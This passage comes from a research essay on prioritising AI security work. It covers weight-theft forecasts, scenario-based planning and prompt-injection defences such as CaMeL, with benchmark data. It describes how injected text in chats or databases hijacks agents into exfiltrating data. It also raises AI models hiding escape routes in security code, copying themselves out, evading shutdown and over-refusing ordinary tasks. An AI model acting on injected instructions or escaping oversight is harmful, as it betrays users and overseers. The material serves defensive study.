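| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers with no particular interest in this target | $10,000 | Weeks |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups and insiders | $1 million | Months |
| SL4 | State agencies in a standard operation | $10 million | A year |
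| SL5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | $1 billion | Several years |

He then splits the scale into one for weights and one for secrets. To reach a given level for weights, a company must have a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding attacker from stealing its best model within two months. To reach the same level for secrets, it must have a 95% chance of keeping the attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte of the 10 most valuable kilobytes of research ideas from the past month.

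Weights are much easier to protect because they are so large. In Dean's figures for December 2026, a thief has to move 2.5 terabytes a month, which is roughly a megabyte every second, day and night. A company can limit the connections that leave its data centres and make such a transfer very difficult. A kilobyte is about 170 words, which an employee can memorise. (Dean says that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth, but the figures he gives, 1 kilobyte against 2 terabytes, make it about two billion times less.)

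The table shows the path he predicted for OpenBrain. The hacking horizon is the time a top team of five people would need for a task at which the company's best model succeeds half the time.

| Date | Weights level | Secrets level | Staff with access to key secrets | Hacking horizon | Chance that a model could copy itself out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 minutes | Under 1% |
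| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1,500 | 50 minutes | Under 1% |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2,000 | 5 hours | Under 1% |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3 | 300 | 24 hours | 1% |
| August 2027 | 4 | 3 | 200 | 400 hours | 4% |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 200,000 hours | 30% |

In 2025, companies have little reason to improve security, because DeepSeek is giving away models nearly as good as theirs. By 2026 their models speed up AI research enough to make a lead worth protecting, so OpenBrain restricts the connections out of its data centres. China steals the weights of its best model anyway, in early 2027. The US government finds out within a month and steps in, and the move from level 3 to level 5 for weights takes about a year. (For secrets, Dean's text puts level 5 in 2028, a little later than his own table.)

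### Defensive work for someone who believes the forecast

The theft happens less than two years after the forecast was published. A defence with a 36-month lead time, begun on the day of publication, would reach wide use in April 2028, after the story ends. Someone who believed the forecast would therefore have started with measures that companies could install in 2026, above all limits on the data that can leave a data centre.

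They would also work on insider threats. Dean expects 20 of OpenBrain's 2,000 staff with privileged access to be leaking secrets by the end of 2026, as spies or under coercion. Researchers would need ways to do their jobs without learning most of what their colleagues know.

Reaching level 5 takes more time than a company is likely to have after it discovers a theft. At a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 27 people answered Dean's questions about it. Seventeen agreed that no AI company would reach level 5 without both government help and a law or strong incentive. Fifteen doubted that it could be done in six months, even if the government made AI security its top defence priority, with more than $100 billion to spend. So the design work has to be done before anyone has agreed to pay for the building work.

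The forecast also gives reasons to protect data centres from the models running inside them. In it, AI systems write most of the security code by late 2027, and Dean points out that a model with its own aims could hide an escape route in that code. Someone who believes the forecast would want methods for checking security software written by AI. In the invented example with three projects, this person chooses hardening and drops the filters. The forecast would give them little reason to work on prompt injection, because the attackers it describes are mostly states and the victims are AI companies.

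### How the forecast compared with events

The authors have graded the story twice. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace and found most of the qualitative ones on pace. The best score on a well-known programming test was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, but OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction.

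The 65% depends on the averaging method. The graders averaged over categories because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple average over all 15 gives 75%. The grade for time horizons is even less certain. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group published, which contained an error.

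In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%, but they were more critical of the security predictions. The story puts OpenBrain at SL3 by mid-2026, and they thought Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that level because neither was secure against current AI agents. They added that security might be better for model weights alone. Dean's supplement predicted SL3 only for weights and kept secrets at SL2 through December 2026, so its separate forecasts may have been more accurate than the story's single grade.

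China had not merged its AI companies into a national project by August, although in the story it does so in mid-2026. The graders thought the prediction that Chinese models would trail by about six months seemed basically right. The theft of the weights is set in early 2027, too late for them to score.

AI hacking ability may have improved as fast as Dean expected, or faster. He forecast that by December 2026 models could complete hacking tasks that take a team of five experts five hours, or 25 hours of expert work. Claude Mythos Preview has already completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, which takes an expert about 20 hours. A single undefended network is limited evidence, but it gives no sign that progress is behind his forecast. Dean may also have expected loss of control too late. He gave models a 1% chance of taking over some of their company's computers unnoticed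 in December 2026, while METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded by June that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

As time passes, the authors estimate how fast events are moving compared with the story and adjust their expectations to match. Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the Automated Coder one month earlier partly for this reason. At 70% to 90% of the story's pace, something that happens 24 months into the story would happen after 27 to 34 months, between July 2027 and February 2028.

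That adjustment works better for test scores than for security. The date of a theft depends on what a foreign government decides and how well a company protects itself, and neither necessarily slows down when AI progress does. If hacking ability develops at 90% of the predicted pace and protection at 50%, companies will be in more danger at each stage than in the scenario, even though everything happens later. A defender should therefore measure attackers' and defenders' progress against the forecast separately.

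### What one detailed story gives a planner, and what it leaves out

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true. He still thinks it is valuable to work out a future in detail and offer specific hypotheses, even when a particular one is unlikely.

The security forecast supports his point. A list of research topics might include "reduce the number of people who know the secrets", but the story also shows when this could become practical for a company. OpenBrain can cut the group from 2,000 people to 300 in four months because AI systems have taken over much of their work. Before that, the same cut would slow its research badly, and managers would probably refuse. A researcher learns from this that methods for dividing up secrets must be ready by the time research becomes automated, and that few companies will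 adopt them earlier.

Detail makes a story less probable, however. If a plot has ten steps, each 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, the whole plot is only about 11% likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often rate a detailed story as more likely than a simpler claim that is part of it, even though the story can't be more likely than the claim.

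Dean's scenario includes some steps that the people he asked thought were less likely than not. In January 2025, ten participants in another session gave a 41.5% chance that OpenAI's planned Stargate data centre, or one of similar size, would meet SL5 before 2028, and a 46.9% chance that the US government would learn of a theft in 2027 within a month. Dean adjusted both estimates upward because his scenario assumes faster AI progress and a more involved government, and the story then treats both as events that happen. This is a reasonable way to write a coherent plot, and he discloses the numbers, but a planner who reads only the plot will see SL5 reached in December 2027 with no sign that it was doubtful.

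A government can make the same mistake even when it forecasts the right kind of disaster. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that an influenza pandemic was the top risk on the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was caused by a coronavirus that people without symptoms could pass on. The plan failed because of this detail, which, according to the paper, preparations for influenza had not anticipated.

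### A method that uses many scenarios

Mengesha and his colleagues wanted to help governments prepare for AI emergencies without first agreeing on which ones will happen. They chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI systems, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class they picked three questions with two possible answers each, which gives eight combinations, and looked for a scenario to fit each combination. If several scenarios fitted, they took the most severe.

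For cyberattacks, the questions are whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many people have the AI system, and whether it acts by itself or a person approves the important steps. One combination could be a criminal gang whose widely available agents attack hospitals without supervision. Another could be a single company's agent that damages outside networks during a test, although nobody meant it to. A planner who thought only about criminals would miss the second case. (Four classes should give 32 scenarios, but the paper speaks of 28 in one place and 29 in another, so some combinations were presumably hard to fill.)

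The team then listed 65 things a government might need to be able to do, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. For every scenario, the rater asks three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- Does this scenario create a need for the capability?
- Could a competent government put it together in time, without having prepared?
- Is it necessary, in the sense that the response fails without it and nothing else can take its place?

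The rater also scores effectiveness and side effects, each from 1 to 3. A side-effect score of 3 means severe harm to other people or harm that lasts for years. Separate scores matter because a measure such as shutting down a region's data centres could be both very effective and very damaging. Each scenario also has a severity level of national, global or existential.

A rating can depend on which point in the scenario is being rated. The rater therefore divides the scenario into steps and finds the earliest one at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know it should act, and the action could reach its target. Monitoring may meet these conditions at the start, but containment usually isn't useful until something has gone wrong.

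A decision rule turns the ratings into a ranking. Each capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets the rule.

| Rule | A scenario counts when the capability |
|---|---|
| No-regret | meets a need, is at least partly effective, and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive only | has a major effect and no severe side effects |
| Do no harm | is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
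| Load-bearing | is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
| Worst case | meets the load-bearing rule in a scenario of existential severity |

"No-regret" has a looser meaning here than "regret" did in the earlier payoff table, because the rule does not compare a capability with the best alternative.

Abbass and colleagues, who studied how many vehicles an army would need in 2025, give a reason for counting scenarios like this. They object to averaging a plan's results over different futures, because only one of those futures will happen, and to planning for the worst future alone, because that overstates what the army needs. Counting the futures in which a plan is good enough avoids both problems, but it discards information about how well the plan does in each.

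### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Two of the 13, getting government institutions to act together and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. The researchers therefore suggest that a government could start on these two before it has settled how much risk it will accept.

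The ranking changed when only decisive measures counted. The score for mobilising institutions fell to 0.04 (one of the 28 scenarios), and the score for containing deployed AI systems rose to 0.32 (nine scenarios), the highest under that rule. Mobilising institutions helps in almost every scenario but rarely ends the crisis. Containment ends it more often, although it helps in fewer scenarios.

The other four rules overlap so much that they will tend to produce similar rankings whatever the ratings are, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. All four count a capability that is "at least partly effective", and two are stricter versions of the other two: anything that passes "do no harm" also passes "no-regret", and anything that passes "worst case" also passes "load-bearing". The rule that changed the order is the only one with a higher bar for effectiveness. A group using this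 method should include some rules that could produce different rankings, such as one that subtracts costs.

The paper also compared how often a scenario needed a capability with how often a government could improvise it, which may be more useful to a defender because it suggests what can wait. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing agencies could do part of the job. Some loss-of-control scenarios also needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes. If that is right, a government that has built half of them may be hardly better off in those scenarios than one that has built none. Similarly, a small team gains little by splitting itself between projects that each need a minimum amount of effort to be useful.

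These results come from the authors' own ratings, which they consider tentative. No government has ever had to contain a rogue AI system on a large scale, so any score for how well containment would work is an informed guess. The authors also tried language models as additional raters, but acknowledge that those ratings must be checked against experts' ratings before anyone relies on them. A full exercise with several raters would need thousands of judgments.

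The method ranks capabilities, but planners must also decide how much money each should get and when to invest. They still need signposts to judge the timing.

### Five worlds for 2030

Mengesha and colleagues checked their scenarios against five possible worlds that the UK Government Office for Science published in June 2026. They found that each scenario could occur in at least two of those worlds, but that the scenarios fitted the world of very fast progress much better than the slowest one, where the fit was only 14%. They conclude that the demand they found is "no-regret" under the government's view of the future. That seems too strong, since a capability for an event that can happen in only two of the five worlds would be wasted in the other three.

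The UK government office began in 2023 with more than 70 experts and five uncertainties about AI, each with two extreme outcomes. It removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13 of 32, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office split job losses and adoption into separate uncertainties, making six, and rewrote every scenario. It gives no probabilities, and it leaves out any action by the UK government so that officials can test their own policies against each scenario.

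Four of the six scores matter most to a security researcher. Each runs from 1 to 5. A high score for access means many companies and countries have leading models, and a high score for security means systems mostly behave as intended and attacks do less damage.

| World | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | What a defender would face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | People restrict agents, and defences mostly keep up with attacks |
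| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Businesses trust agents with a lot, and criminals have strong downloadable models |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | Agents do month-long tasks, with people still checking most work |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | Agents run whole projects, including in payment systems |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | The leading AI system hides its aims and controls critical systems |

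Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score. In both, progress slows after 2028, AI writes nearly all code, and systems still need occasional human help. But security differs greatly between them, so a researcher could not know which one to prepare for from a capability forecast alone, even a perfect one. In Slow Burn, people give agents limited access because of public opposition, legal liability and doubts about reliability. In Open Frontier, businesses often give agents significant access and autonomy, and anyone can download a strong model and remove its safeguards. Criminals automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and rogue systems sometimes evade shutdown and gather resources.

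### Rating a research project

A security group can use the same matrix with research projects in place of government capabilities and one change to the gates. Mengesha and colleagues ask whether a government could improvise a capability once trouble starts. For research, a "yes" means that the project can wait. The group also has to check the lead-time condition.

The earlier project to isolate AI agents from a company's network would be in wide use in April 2030 if it started in October 2026. The illustrative ratings below compare Slow Burn with Take-Off for this project.

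| Question | Slow Burn | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a need? | Yes: agents still delete files, and attackers hijack them | Yes: a model is working against its operators |
| Could people build it after the need becomes obvious? | Mostly: models change slowly and the damage is limited | No: the leading system outperforms experts from 2029 |
| Would it be ready if work started in October 2026? | Late for some attacks, but useful for years afterwards | No: it arrives about a year after it is needed |
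| Is it necessary? | No: people already restrict and check agents | Yes: human checks have become a formality |
| Effectiveness, 1 to 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Side effects, 1 to 3 | 1: some inconvenience | 2: it also slows the agents that defenders use |

Under the no-regret rule, the project passes in Slow Burn and fails in Take-Off. Its low score in Take-Off has two separate causes. The defence comes too late, and a system that outperforms experts might get around it even if it came sooner. The team can deal with the delay by releasing a simpler version in 2028. It can only find out whether the defence would stop such a system by testing its isolation against increasingly strong agents. If the simpler version arrives in time and its isolation holds, effectiveness in Take-Off rises to 2 or 3 and the project passes in both scenarios.

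To rank projects, the group rates each one the same way. Suppose it adds Open Frontier and gives these scores for effectiveness, with no severe side effects anywhere. It also assumes that hardening would be finished before 2029.

| Project | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Take-Off | Worlds with 2 or more | Worlds with 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent limits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
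| Hardening | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Agent limits get only a 2 in Open Frontier because they protect a business from its own agents but not from agents that criminals run. Hardening gets a 1 there because a thief gains little from stealing weights when free models are nearly as good. The weights are worth a great deal in Take-Off, where companies have stopped releasing their leading models.

Agent limits are the better choice if the group wants a project that is fairly effective in most futures, and hardening is better if it wants one that is decisive in a single future. More forecasting would not settle which of these the group should want, though colleagues who disagree about it may believe they are disagreeing about timelines.

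### Whose scenarios

Sceptics object that people who write scenarios choose the futures they already care about, so the results restate their own opinions as numbers. In the mid-2000s, for example, the US government derived a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of them were about terrorism. If each scenario counts equally, a capability useful only against terrorists scores 80%, while one useful in all the other emergencies scores 20%. The scenarios continued to shape the list long after the threats had changed.

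The same thing can happen in the small example. If the group's members worry mostly about fast progress, they might write four more variations on Take-Off, in which the projects score as they did in the original. Hardening is then at least fairly effective in five of the seven scenarios and agent limits in two, so the ranking reverses although no score has changed.

Choosing the yes-or-no questions in advance helps because the authors have to fill in combinations they would not have thought of, and readers can see what they varied. But the choice of questions is also a matter of opinion, and Mengesha and colleagues admit that another team would have chosen different ones. The five British worlds have gaps too. They mostly assume that more capable AI leads to wider use, which their authors acknowledge could be wrong, and none has AI that outperforms experts while people tightly control it.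 In such a world, agent limits would add little, and states would still want to steal the weights. Adding it to the three worlds in the table would bring hardening level with agent limits, at two worlds each.

Counting scenarios equally amounts to a forecast, because it treats them all as equally important. Mengesha and colleagues prefer it to explicit weights, which they fear would reintroduce prediction. Explicit weights seem better for a research group, as long as it tries a range of them. With the three original worlds and the rule that a project must score at least 2, agent limits rank first whenever Take-Off has less than half the total weight. Adding variations of Take-Off doesn't change that result if they all share its weight.

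The objection applies more strongly to a single story. *AI 2027* also reflects its authors' worries, and both of its endings belong to the same story of very fast progress. Its advantage is detail, which a set of short sketches can't match. A group could combine the two methods by using a set of contrasting futures to choose its project, then writing out the two most different futures month by month to find the point at which the defence arrives too late. It should ask someone who expects a plateau to write one of them.

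## Experiments on whether defences built today hold against stronger models

Even a defence finished on time is wasted work if it fails on the models people use by then. Prompt injection is a good problem for studying this, because researchers have tried many defences against it on models of very different strength. Behavioural defences train the model to ignore injected instructions, or use a filter to remove them before the model reads them. Defences by design assume that an attacker may fool the model, so they restrict the data and tools the model can reach.

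### Whether larger models resist attacks better

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared models from two families, the largest more than a thousand times the size of the smallest. In most tasks, the model chose between two answers, such as whether or not an email was spam. An attack succeeded if adding text to the input changed an answer the model had previously got right.

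Among models without safety training, larger ones were not consistently harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack worked almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse under attack than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training had a more reliable effect. In each round the researchers attacked the model, added the attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of these and ordinary examples. After five rounds the attacks' success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power. Large models kept most of their protection against attacks that differed slightly from those in training, but no model reliably kept it against attacks that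 differed more.

For a model of any given size, attackers had the advantage, because when a defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling their own. But as models grew, attacks needed more computing power relative to defence, so Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually have the advantage. That extrapolates well beyond the largest model in this comparison, which had 12 billion parameters, and they warn that resisting today's best attacks does not guarantee safety later.

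*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reached a similar result with three models of up to 7 billion parameters. The larger models took more effort to attack, but their resistance did not improve to match. The models came from one of the two families Howe and colleagues had used, so the check is only partly independent.

An agent can also become easier to hijack as it improves, because it gets better at carrying out the attacker's instructions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 office, banking and travel tasks into which testers plant injections.

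| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded without extra protection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% |

The weakest model was hard to hijack, probably because it could finish few tasks of any kind. The other four were capable, but the middle two were easy to hijack, while the two strongest mostly resisted. A researcher who had tested only the three weakest might have forecast that stronger models would be even easier to hijack. However, Fable 5 often refused ordinary tasks on this benchmark, so its low hijacking rate may partly reflect refusals.

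Published defences have often failed once testers adapted their attacks to them, so the zero result for GPT-5.5 is not very reassuring. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that it may reflect which attacks the benchmark contains.

### Laboratories' results across successive models

Anthropic tests its browser agents with an adaptive attacker that gets 100 attempts in each environment. Without extra safeguards, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 and 8.0% against the later Opus 4.5. Improved safeguards cut the rates to 2.0% and 1.4%. Adding the safeguards to Sonnet 4 therefore helped more than switching to Opus 4.5 without them.

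According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 report on Opus 4.8 gave much higher attack success rates without safeguards: 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview. The test probably became harder, since Anthropic's models are unlikely to have become several times easier to hijack after Opus 4.5. If so, the two sets of figures don't form a single trend. Within the second set, newer models did better, and safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%.

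The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the next model, Opus 5, failed in all 129 browser scenarios. If those were a random sample of the scenarios agents encounter, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of them (at 95% confidence). Attackers do not choose their targets at random, so the real uncertainty is larger. The article also notes that OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

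Results also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be 38% and over 99%. Evidently some targets resist repeated attempts while others fail early, and defenders can't tell from an average rate which kind they have.

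The setting a model works in can matter even more. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, at least one of 200 attacks succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

Agents with more autonomy read more text from strangers, which gives attackers more attempts. If a new model halves the chance that a prompt injection works, but an agent built on it encounters ten times as many injections, the expected number of successful attacks rises fivefold.

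A trained defence can work less well on harder tasks even when the model stays the same. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, on open-ended tasks where the agent has to adapt as it works. Attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo, and the model completed 53.4% of tasks under attack, compared with about 80% on AgentDojo.

Behavioural defences can improve a great deal, but someone has to renew them for each model and each new kind of work. The developer is in the best position to do that. If an outside group tunes a filter to one model, the developer's next release may make that filter obsolete. The group would probably do better to work on training methods or harder tests, which others can apply to later models.

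### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

Willison proposed an early defence based on system design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). It uses two models, one that can act but never reads untrusted text and the other that reads that text but cannot act.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, builds on this idea. Carlini was one of its authors. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after what he considered two and a half years of alarmingly little progress. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

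1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the emails or web pages the program will fetch.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
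4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or blocks the call.

Suppose a user asks an assistant running CaMeL to find Bob's address in a group chat and tell him that the meeting is at three. The privileged model writes a plan with three steps: read the chat, extract the address and send the message. An attacker who has posted in the chat cannot add a fourth step, because the plan already exists, but they may still trick the quarantined model into returning their own address as Bob's. The two-model split alone would not stop this. However, CaMeL also labels the address as coming from untrusted text, so a policy can block the message or ask the user to confirm it. CaMeL can therefore limit what the attacker's text changes without having to detect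 it, as a filter must.

### What CaMeL costs

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) used AgentDojo to test CaMeL and several other defences on 15 models with downloadable weights, 13 of them small. The table gives averages, including those for their own system, CapLite.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
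| Progent | 43.8% | 4.9% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 3.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 1.5% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, but it also lost more than half of the ordinary work. Small models often wrote programs that did not run, and one did so in 68% of attempts. *SecureClaw* (2026) found the same trade-off in an adapted version of CaMeL, which blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 but was slightly less secure.

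Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT also enforce rules in code, but the agent's own model writes those rules for each task. Attacks succeeded on most of the 15 models. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate against Progent rose from 3.0% on the smallest model to 14.2% on the largest. Larger models were easier to inject, and the rules they wrote were not good enough to compensate. These systems resemble defences by design but still depend on the model's behaviour, so enforcement in code is not enough reason to expect them to last.

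CaMeL does seem to hurt performance less when the underlying model is better. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which implies about 27 points for the other three. A stronger model writes better programs and is better at planning for results it hasn't seen yet. However, five models are too few to establish a trend, and team member Ilia Shumailov helped create CaMeL. Xu and colleagues found no overall link between a model's ability and how often its programs failed, although failures were rarer in the larger models of one family.

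CaMeL also needs more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that GPT-4o used nearly three times as many tokens on the median task with CaMeL as without it, and the 15 models in the table used more than three times as many on average. Cheaper models would make the extra tokens easier to accept, but not the unfinished tasks.

### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it offers no protection if an attacker persuades the user to paste in a harmful instruction. It also lets misleading text reach the user, for example in a summary that repeats an attacker's request to forward a file. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe both gaps and add that a company with hundreds of tools would have to write and maintain a policy for each. They work for a security company and cite some sources wrongly, but these criticisms follow from CaMeL's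 design. They regarded CaMeL as an academic prototype.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that the interpreter itself tracks information incompletely. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain that a value can keep a "trusted" label even though untrusted data determined it. Secrets can also leak indirectly, for instance through how long a program takes to run.

A more basic problem appears when agents delegate work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second summarised the result, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. CaMeL protected each agent separately. But the third agent received the summary as part of its instructions, so an injection hidden in the database became a trusted command, and the agent also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any such hierarchy of agents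 has this weakness if it reads untrusted data and its agents can freely pass results to one another.

The researchers' repair sends instructions and data through separate channels. It reduced successful attacks from 0.2% to zero on AgentDojo's multi-agent version, and lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on the maintenance tasks. The repair is an encouraging sign that work on CaMeL will stay useful. A change in how people use agents broke the guarantee, but the principle behind it still held, and the researchers could extend the existing software.

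Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. A rule can require, for example, that a security agent get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan breaks a rule, the privileged model receives an explanation and tries again. The check handles loops conservatively and sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### Whether autonomy makes the restrictions too costly

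A company will keep a restriction only if it prevents more harm than it costs in lost work. Let u be the drop in task completion, a the drop in the attack success rate, q the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack, V the value of a completed task and L the loss from a successful attack. Ignoring the cost of tokens, the restriction is worth keeping when:

q × a × L > u × V

For the 15 models that Xu and colleagues tested, CaMeL has a u of 34.5 points and an a of 16.5 points. If one task in a thousand contains an attack, the loss from a successful attack must be more than about 2,100 times the value of a task. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, u is only 13.4 points, but these models already resist most of the benchmark's attacks, so a is about 0.75 points. The loss must then be about 18,000 times the value of a task. (This combines results from two benchmarks, so it is only a rough comparison.)

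CaMeL therefore has smaller drawbacks with better models, but it may still become harder to justify because those models appear to need it less. How much they need it depends on attacks that the benchmark leaves out. If a determined attacker succeeded 30% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against a protected one, the required ratio would fall from 18,000 to about 450.

Greater autonomy raises L, because the agent can do more damage, and q, because it reads more untrusted text. It probably raises u as well. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of the ordinary tasks that failed under CaMeL failed because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the method to agents that operate a computer through its screen, found that plans had to be long to cover every situation the agent might meet.

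Planning a whole week this way would be much harder, because a user who tells an agent to run the mailbox until Friday has not said whom to pay or write to. CapLite lets an agent send things only to recipients the user has named in the request or confirmed, so the agent would keep stopping to ask. Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) quotes researchers who acknowledge that their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. But companies buy autonomous agents largely to handle arbitrary tasks.

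Restrictions could stay in use if they covered only the most dangerous actions. Tallam and Miller suggest letting an agent read freely, asking for a quick confirmation when it changes the user's own files, and applying full checks to payments and outgoing email. They have not shown experimentally that this works for CaMeL, and people who see too many confirmation requests start approving them without reading. Still, if the mailbox agent makes ten payments a week, ten approvals are little work. An agent that sends a thousand emails would need another safeguard, such as a list of approved recipients. Finding limits that people will tolerate on week-long tasks seems a better use of research time now than stopping the last 0.14% of attacks on short ones.

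### What each defence assumes about later models

CaMeL assumes that the privileged model is trying to do what the user asked. A model with its own aims could write a harmful plan, and only CaMeL's policies could block it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses a more demanding test, in which evaluators insert a harmful tool call, as if an attacker already controlled the model, and check whether the surrounding software blocks it. The result depends little on which model they use, so it should remain informative for longer than a test of whether one model can be tricked.

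| Defence | What must remain true | What could end its usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter tuned to known attacks | Attackers keep using similar text | A new method of attack or a new model |
| Adversarial training | Developers repeat it for each model, and it extends to unfamiliar attacks | Attackers' spending grows faster than the protection |
| CaMeL | The privileged model serves the user and can plan the task in advance | Open-ended work, or a model that pursues its own aims |
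| Limits that assume a hijacked model | The model cannot break the software that enforces them | A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities, or users who remove the limits |

The last row matters for the invented example, where the choice of project depended on whether agent limits still work under fast growth. A proof about CaMeL's design applies to any future model, but only if the software matches the design. *The LLMbda Calculus* shows that it does not match completely, and models are quickly getting better at finding such mistakes. Tests on a present model can reveal mistakes for people to fix before a later model finds them, but they cannot show that the later model will fail to get past the defence.

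Two defences with the same test score can also have very different prospects. *The Same Zero* (2026) compared a defence that relies mainly on prompting with one called VAL. Both stopped every attack in the first setting. In the second, a set of banking tasks, 1.9% of attacks (about 11 of 576) got past the prompting defence and 0.5% (about 3) got past VAL. In the third, the rates were 6.2% and zero, but with only 16 trials that is a difference of one attack. The banking results suggest that VAL holds up better, and the third setting adds almost no evidence.

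A research group can estimate how quickly its defence loses value by testing it against newer models. It could tune a filter using only models from 2024, freeze it, and test it against models from 2025 and 2026, with attackers who have had time to study it. If the filter works on the 2025 models but fails on the 2026 ones, it lasted between one and two years, and the group can compare that with the filter's lead time. The group should test limits on agents the same way and record how many ordinary tasks they block as well as how many attacks they stop, because people may switch the limits off long before a model can get around them.

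## Earlier security research done ahead of the threat, and how it turned out

Testing an old filter on newer models covers two or three years at most. Security researchers have also worked ahead of threats over much longer periods, and four cases are old enough to compare what people expected with what happened.

| Case | Start | Usable defence | Wide use | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes that fool image classifiers | 2013 | None that is reliable | None | No known case by 2023 |
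| MD5, a broken hash function | 1993 | By 2002 | Incomplete in 2012 | Malware discovered in 2012 |
| Encryption that resists quantum computers | 2016 | 2024 | Planned for 2035 | None yet |
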